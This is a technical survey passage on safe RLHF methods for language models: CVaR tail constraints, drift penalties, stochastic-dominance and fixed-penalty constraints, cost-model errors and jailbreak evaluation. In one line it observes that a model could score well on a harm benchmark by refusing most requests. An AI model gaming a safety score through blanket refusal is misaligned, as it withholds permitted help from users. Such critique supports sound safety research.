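Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give a harmless response with a reward of 1 or a harmful one with a reward of 2 and a cost of 1. Without the drift penalty, the best policy switches from always giving the harmful response to never giving it as λ passes 1, as with the two-policy robot in the previous section. With the drift penalty at β = 0.1, the share of harmful responses falls smoothly, from 50% at λ = 1 to 5% at λ ≈ 1.29 and 1% at λ ≈ 1.46. A fixed λ can therefore produce a mixture of the two responses, but it cannot eliminate the harmful one.

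The formula also suggests that training is less likely to produce rare severe harm than the constraint alone implies. At λ = 1 and β = 0.1, each extra unit of cost makes a response about 22,000 times less likely if the reward and reference probability stay the same. But the formula describes the exact optimum. If training never samples the severe response, the model has no data from which to learn to avoid it.

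A language model does not need the budget variable that earlier methods added to the state. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) uses such a variable for tasks in which reward accumulates over steps, and shows how to convert the resulting policy into one that computes the budget from the history. For a language model, the text so far is already the full history, so any penalty computed from the text depends only on the current state. However, the starting threshold η for CVaR is not in the text, so the designer has to fix it or have a second model supply it.

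### Tails over prompts and tails over responses

A response is random for two reasons, because the prompt varies and because the model can answer the same prompt in different ways. "The worst 5%" can therefore mean the worst 5% of all responses to all prompts or the worst 5% of responses to each prompt. Suppose a harmful response costs 50 and any other response costs 0. One model gives a harmful response whenever it receives one particular 1% of prompts, while another does so 1% of the time on every prompt:

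| | Harm on 1% of prompts | Harm in 1% of responses to every prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| CVaR of all responses, δ = 0.05 | 10 | 10 |
| CVaR for each prompt, averaged over prompts | 0.5 | 10 |

In the first model, all responses to a given prompt have the same cost, so the per-prompt CVaR equals the mean and does not reflect the tail. Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into answering harmful requests, would be expected to produce this pattern. The averaged per-prompt CVaR is never higher than the CVaR of all responses together, so limiting it is not a safe approximation of limiting the overall tail. Even requiring CVaR ≤ d for every prompt would not keep the overall CVaR within d. With δ = 0.05 and d = 10, suppose half of the prompts always lead to a cost of 10, while the other half lead to a cost of 50 in 1% of responses and 0 otherwise. Every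 prompt then has a CVaR of 10, but the CVaR of all responses is (0.005 × 50 + 0.045 × 10)/0.05 = 14. A limit for every prompt would still guarantee the chance constraint P(C > d) ≤ δ over all responses, because the constraint would hold for each prompt, but none of the methods below sets such a limit.

### Training on the worst responses

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models*, applied CVaR to RLHF. Their method raises the reward of the worst responses rather than limiting cost. They tested it with GPT-2 and GPT-J on three text-generation tasks and reported better results than ordinary RLHF, both across all prompts and on negative or toxic ones.

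*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu et al., 2026) describes the objective of risk-averse RLHF as the CVaR over responses to each prompt, averaged over prompts. However, the algorithm ranks sampled responses by reward and updates the model on those with the lowest reward. If it ranks responses to different prompts together, the selected responses may come mainly from the hardest prompts, and the tail would then be taken over prompts and responses jointly.

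Risk-averse RLHF needs a separate training run for each tail fraction δ. Liu and colleagues train one model that receives δ as an input, so a user can adjust its caution later. They also take the tail over responses to one prompt and raise low reward instead of limiting cost. Their reward includes the drift penalty:

G = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

The lowest values of G can therefore include harmless responses that the reference model would rarely write. A second neural network predicts the threshold η for each prompt and each δ. Training adjusts this threshold along with the policy, as in the algorithms by Chow and colleagues. An inaccurate threshold again makes the constraint more cautious, at least when the expectations are exact.

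The main experiments used Pythia-70M, a very small language model. On a task about avoiding harmful answers, a cost model supplied the score, with the sign reversed so that higher is safer:

| Model | Worst 20% of responses | Worst 80% of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| Risk-averse RLHF, trained on the worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Risk-averse RLHF, trained on the worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 |
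| Liu and colleagues' adjustable model | 8.54 | 9.19 |

Training on a smaller tail greatly improved the worst responses. The adjustable model did no better than the one trained on the worst 10%. Their scores differed by much less than the standard deviation, which was about 0.2 over five runs. On this task, a user would lose nothing by always choosing the most cautious setting. The task of writing positive film reviews gives a better reason to adjust δ. On that task, the model trained on the worst 10% scored 0.66 and 0.79 on the same two measures, the one trained on the worst 90% scored 0.29 and 0.89, and the adjustable model scored 0.67 and 0.90. But the standard deviations of 0.19 to 0.26 are too large for firm conclusions.

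The harm task also had no separate measure of helpfulness, so a model could score well by refusing most requests. The smallest tail fraction in training was 10%, so the results provide little evidence about failures that occur once in a thousand responses.

### Comparing the whole cost distribution with the reference model's

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, constrain cost while still maximising a separate reward for helpfulness. Their tail covers prompts and responses together. The aim is first-order stochastic dominance, which means that the trained model has a cost no higher than the reference model's at every quantile. If Q(q) is the cost at position q when one lines up all responses from cheapest to dearest, the constraint is

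∫ w(q) · (Q_ref(q) − Q_π(q))+ dq ≥ κ, with q running from 0 to 1.

The integral adds up the improvements over the reference model at each quantile, weighted by w. Equal weights correspond to the mean, and putting all the weight on the highest 10% of costs corresponds to CVaR with δ = 0.1.

The constraint counts only the quantiles where cost falls. Suppose the reference model has a cost of 20 in its worst tenth of responses and 0 otherwise, while the trained model has a cost of 500 in its worst tenth and −20 otherwise. With equal weights, the counted improvement is 0.9 × 20 = 18, so the trained model satisfies a constraint of κ = 10 even though its average cost is 32, up from the reference model's 2. Every model that lowers the average cost by κ satisfies the equal-weight constraint, but so do some that raise it, so the constraint is looser than the matching limit in Safe RLHF.

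CVaR weights don't remove the problem, because the worst tenth can improve in most places and get worse at its extreme. If nine tenths of that tail improve from 20 to 0 while the last tenth rises to 500, the measured improvement is again 18, but CVaR rises from 20 to 50. Chittepu and colleagues prove that CVaR falls by at least κ if none of the weighted quantiles gets worse, and state that the amounts by which quantiles get worse typically approach zero as training converges. The constraint itself does little to cause this, because once a quantile is above the reference model's, a small change in it does not affect the integral, apart from a slight effect of the smoothing used in training. Applying the constraint to improvements minus deteriorations would solve this, since with these weights that difference is exactly the reduction in CVaR.

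They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, with κ = 10 and seven sets of weights. For comparison, they trained a Safe RLHF model with its average cost limited to −10, since the reference model's average was about 0. The cost model judged 55% of the reference model's responses safe. A separate language model, GPT-4o-mini, also compared responses to HarmBench, a collection of adversarial prompts that were not part of the training. The last four sets of weights in the table increase gradually towards the highest costs:

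| Weights | Safe according to the cost model | HarmBench: wins / ties / losses against Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – |
| Equal | 92% | 38% / 22% / 40% |
| VaR | 88% | 40% / 29% / 32% |
| CVaR | 97% | 29% / 47% / 25% |
| Linear | 94% | 34% / 37% / 29% |
| Wang | 96% | 25% / 50% / 26% |
| Power | 96% | 30% / 49% / 21% |
| Exponential | 96% | 28% / 52% / 20% |

The CVaR version had a lower cost than Safe RLHF in its worst tenth of responses but a higher average cost, as expected from its focus on the tail. It was also less helpful according to the reward model. Its lead of about four percentage points on HarmBench is smaller than the variation between the three training runs. The power weights gave the clearest advantage on HarmBench, with about the same helpfulness as Safe RLHF. These comparisons measure how often one response is less harmful than another, not how harmful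 the worst responses were.

### A fixed penalty on the average

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, limit the average cost over prompts and responses, so their method has no tail in either sense. They replace the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − λ · max( E[c(x, y)] − d, 0 ).

They prove that the optimal policy exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ ≥ R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest absolute reward. This is the general fixed-penalty bound applied to average cost. The proof assumes that the best policy within the limit has a reward of at least 0. If rewards can be negative, the rewards of two policies can differ by as much as 2R_max, so λ must be twice as large. For example, with rewards between −1 and 1 and ε = 0.05, λ must be at least 40 instead of 20.

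The cost in this method lies between 0 and 1, so a limit of d = 0.5 on its average would allow half of all responses to have the highest possible cost. In an experiment with λ = 30, every response scored as safe, including those to jailbreaks, but helpfulness dropped considerably. When λ varied between 3 and 10, only about half of the jailbreak responses scored as safe.

Pandit and colleagues also propose checking individual responses when the model is in use. The model writes ten candidates, and the system selects the one with the highest value of r − λ · max(c − d, 0). With non-negative rewards and the same λ, the selected response exceeds the limit by at most ε, provided at least one candidate is within it. If only 10% of the model's responses to a prompt are within the limit, all ten candidates will exceed it 35% of the time. In the published test, more than 90% of responses were safe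 with this check, compared with 60% for Safe RLHF.

### Errors in the cost model

When Safe RLHF's successors use a learned score, their guarantees apply to that score, which can differ from actual harm. Pandit and colleagues measured the difference for their own cost model, which they trained on 2,500 responses labelled safe or unsafe. The cost model classified 898 of their language model's responses to 1,000 prompts as safe, but human experts found 56 of those 898 (6.2%) unsafe. At that error rate, a policy whose responses were all classified as safe would still exceed a 5% limit on harmful responses.

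The cost model from Safe RLHF had a similar error rate among the responses it passed, but it passed far fewer. It classified only 94 of 1,000 Safe RLHF responses as safe, while the other cost model passed 714 that the experts confirmed were safe. Pandit and colleagues attribute this to a sensitivity to words such as "dangerous", which can appear in a refusal. Such a low pass rate is surprising for a policy trained to satisfy this kind of model. The pass rate was 93% in the experiment by Chittepu and colleagues, which used easier prompts and newly trained models. Differences in the prompts or the score's scale may explain part of the gap.

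The training data can also shift the scores. Training on a comparison between two safe responses raises the cost of the less safe one, and the number of possible comparisons grows faster than the number of safe-or-unsafe labels. Five responses have five labels but ten possible comparisons. In a simplified calculation, Pandit and colleagues show that two comparisons per label are enough to give a safe response a positive cost, which classifies it as harmful.

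Tail-sensitive methods depend heavily on how the score reflects severity. Under the standard model of comparisons, a difference of 10 in cost means people would judge one response more harmful with odds of about 22,000 to 1. That difference measures how consistently people would rank the two responses, which need not match how much damage each would do. Labels of only "safe" or "unsafe" contain even less information about severity. A rude remark and instructions for a weapon might both score 0.99, in which case CVaR adds little to a limit on the share of harmful responses.

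Wrong labels also do more damage under CVaR. Ni and Lai explain that an error in the reward of a tail episode can count up to 1/δ times as much as it would in an average. For problems with known transition probabilities and a simple form of reward, they prove a bound on the total performance lost during training. In this bound, the loss from deliberately flipped labels grows with 1/δ, while the loss from ordinary sampling noise grows with 1/√δ. Narrowing the tail from the worst 10% of episodes to the worst 1% therefore multiplies the first by 10 and the second by about 3.

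Du and colleagues define their constraint using the true cost instead of the learned one and prove bounds on how far the trained model can violate it. Their proof assumes that human judgements follow the standard comparison model. When training uses only existing data, the bounds also depend on how well those data cover the possible prompts and responses.

### Prompts outside the training set

All these constraints average over a particular distribution of prompts. If jailbreaks make up 1% of the training prompts and succeed half the time, they lead to harmful responses on only 0.5% of those prompts. But a user who sends only jailbreaks gets a harmful response from the same model half the time.

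Pandit and colleagues tested 120 jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Their cost model classified 98 of the responses from Safe RLHF as unsafe, compared with 14 from their new method. They had used the same cost model to train the new method's policy, so the comparison favours that policy. In a separate test, people compared responses to 1,172 prompts and preferred the new method to Safe RLHF for harmlessness 59% of the time, counting ties as half. The two methods differ in both the cost model and the penalty, so neither result shows how much the fixed penalty contributed.

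Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model meets its limit on expected cost. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a final check that uses separate data to calculate an upper confidence bound on that cost. The bound accounts for chance variation in the sample but not for errors in the cost model or for new kinds of prompt.

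Liu and colleagues suggest that people could score several responses to each prompt, and that researchers could then average the worst scores. This would measure the tail without a cost model, but it would take a lot of work. For δ = 0.05, each prompt needs 20 responses for one to fall in the tail, so a test with 1,000 prompts would require 20,000 human ratings.
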